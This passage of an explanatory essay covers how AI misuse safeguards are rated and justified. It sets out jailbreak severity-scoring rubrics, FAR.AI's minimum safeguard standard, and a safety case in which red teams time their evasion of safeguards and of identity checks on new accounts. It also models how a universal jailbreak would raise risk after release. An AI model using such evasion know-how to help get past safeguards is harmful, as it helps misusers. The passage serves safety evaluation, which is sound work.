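The Forum also changed the scoring. It rates each criterion from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Severity and likelihood add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores, which presumably means that a jailbreak can't rate high just because it is easy to use, or low just because it is hard to use.

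| Criterion | Anthropic's July draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | Highest if the model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Breadth, or capability scope | Zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability | Zero if it works for one action or target; highest if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
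| Ease of weaponization, or deployment | Higher if the attacker needs less effort and less skill with AI models | Zero if an expert has to steer the model; highest if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Discoverability, or ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Zero if it takes very heavy spending on queries, privileged access or special infrastructure |

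Under the Forum's description of ease of deployment, a technique that fails 49 times in 50 could still score highly if a novice's program can run it unattended. That is the right result when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. The Forum also counts the attacker's spending on queries, which FAR.AI tried to measure, but it includes only the spending needed to find the technique.

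Version 1.0 is provisional. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### An argument for releasing the model

A severity scale rates jailbreaks that someone has found, but a company about to release a model also has to consider jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

One option is a minimum test. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards defines attacks that a leading model should withstand, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a floor built entirely from defences that other developers already run. A model that fails is open to publicly documented attacks, which is a strong argument against releasing it. Passing doesn't settle whether to release a model, since FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), warns that meeting the standard doesn't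 make a model secure. On the leaderboard, FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but even that result doesn't show how much harm the model's safeguards would let through.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to estimate that harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their hypothetical developer must show that its guarded AI assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, T, through a dangerous project such as making a weapon. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on the project.

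The developer first measures how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the project, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to open a new account to their totals. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks and open new accounts.

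The developer then estimates how many novices would put in that much effort. The yearly risk is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance that t days of work succeed. The developer estimates p(t) for a world without the assistant and for one with an unguarded assistant. Safeguards shift the second curve to the right. If a novice needs t days with the unguarded assistant, and evading safeguards for the same requests takes E days, the guarded assistant gives the same chance of success after t + E days. The uplift is the yearly risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant, and it has to stay below T.

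The table uses invented numbers. Ten novices a year start a project that needs 120 answers, at three a day. One in ten of those who get all the answers succeeds, and nobody succeeds without the assistant. The share of novices still working after t days is e^(−t/30). The developer's threshold is 0.05 successes a year.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who last that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
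| No safeguards | 40 | 26% | 0.26 |
| Safeguards that add 60 days | 100 | 3.6% | 0.036 |
| Same safeguards, but one novice in 20 never gives up | 100 | 8.4% | 0.084 |
| Same safeguards, but twice as many attempts | 100 | 3.6% | 0.071 |
| Universal jailbreak that adds only one day | 41 | 25% | 0.25 |

In the case in the second row, the developer could release the model. Anyone patient enough could get past the safeguards, but few novices are that patient.

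### How patient are the attackers?

The third row shows how much the argument depends on a few very determined people. If one novice in 20 never gives up, no delay can bring the risk below 0.05 successes a year. The developer has to rely on experts' guesses about f(t), because few people attempt such projects, and those who do seldom answer surveys. Clymer and colleagues list "expert assessment" as the evidence for several key claims, including that the model's parameters are conservative.

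Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts a year. That would be wrong if a capable assistant encouraged people to start projects they would otherwise never have considered, as in the fourth row. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, here by assuming more attempts. They also treat time as the only way the assistant affects risk. This leaves out the chance of arrest, which makes the estimate too high and therefore conservative.

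Another assumption is that a novice gains little from more than a fixed number of answers a day. This matters because the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block newly detected jailbreaks. At three answers a day, a jailbreak must survive about 40 updates to provide all 120 answers. At one answer a minute, the novice would have them all in two hours, before the next update. The assumption is more believable for laboratory work, where people may not know what to ask until an experiment fails, than for cyberattacks, where an AI agent can carry out many steps itself.

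Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question. They accept that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious harm, and they say a representative set of requests is harder to write when there are many routes to harm. Both problems apply to cyberattacks, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute. A single working exploit for widely used software could be enough to do serious harm, and nobody could list every piece of software that attackers might target. Their approach therefore fits the long weapons projects in Greenblatt's example better than the case that led to the government's order.

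### What happens when the safeguards weaken

Even if the estimate is right at launch, it can be wrong a month later, because far more people can attack a released model and share what they find. A red team more skilled than the average novice isn't enough, since novices can copy the best published jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working after release and look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

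To check whether a month is enough, they simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because novices still need time to finish their projects. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who needs one month to respond would have about two months to notice the jailbreak. A jailbreak that a group keeps to itself, as Boko Haram reportedly does, could easily stay hidden longer.

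The Fable 5 case offers some evidence about the month. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the order, but the technique was narrow, others had described it to Anthropic, and the model was offline. A universal jailbreak could take much longer to fix. Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

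If the fix takes too long, the safety case relies on the developer to restrict access to its own model. The evidence that it would do so is its own written policy. In June Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak. That is consistent with such a policy, because a narrow jailbreak may leave the total risk below T. But a company following the policy might one day have to cut off all those customers because of a forecast, before anyone had been harmed. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, so a company that wanted to keep its model available could easily find reasons to doubt the forecast. More cautious estimates would trigger more unnecessary withdrawals, which Clymer and colleagues warn could amount to "crying wolf".

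An outside body could enforce the threshold instead, and the June order shows that a government can take a model offline within days. If the developer had published an estimate of the total risk, the outside body could judge a new bypass against it. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's return compares the model with its rivals and describes its safeguards, but it gives no such estimate and no level of risk at which the company would withdraw the model voluntarily.
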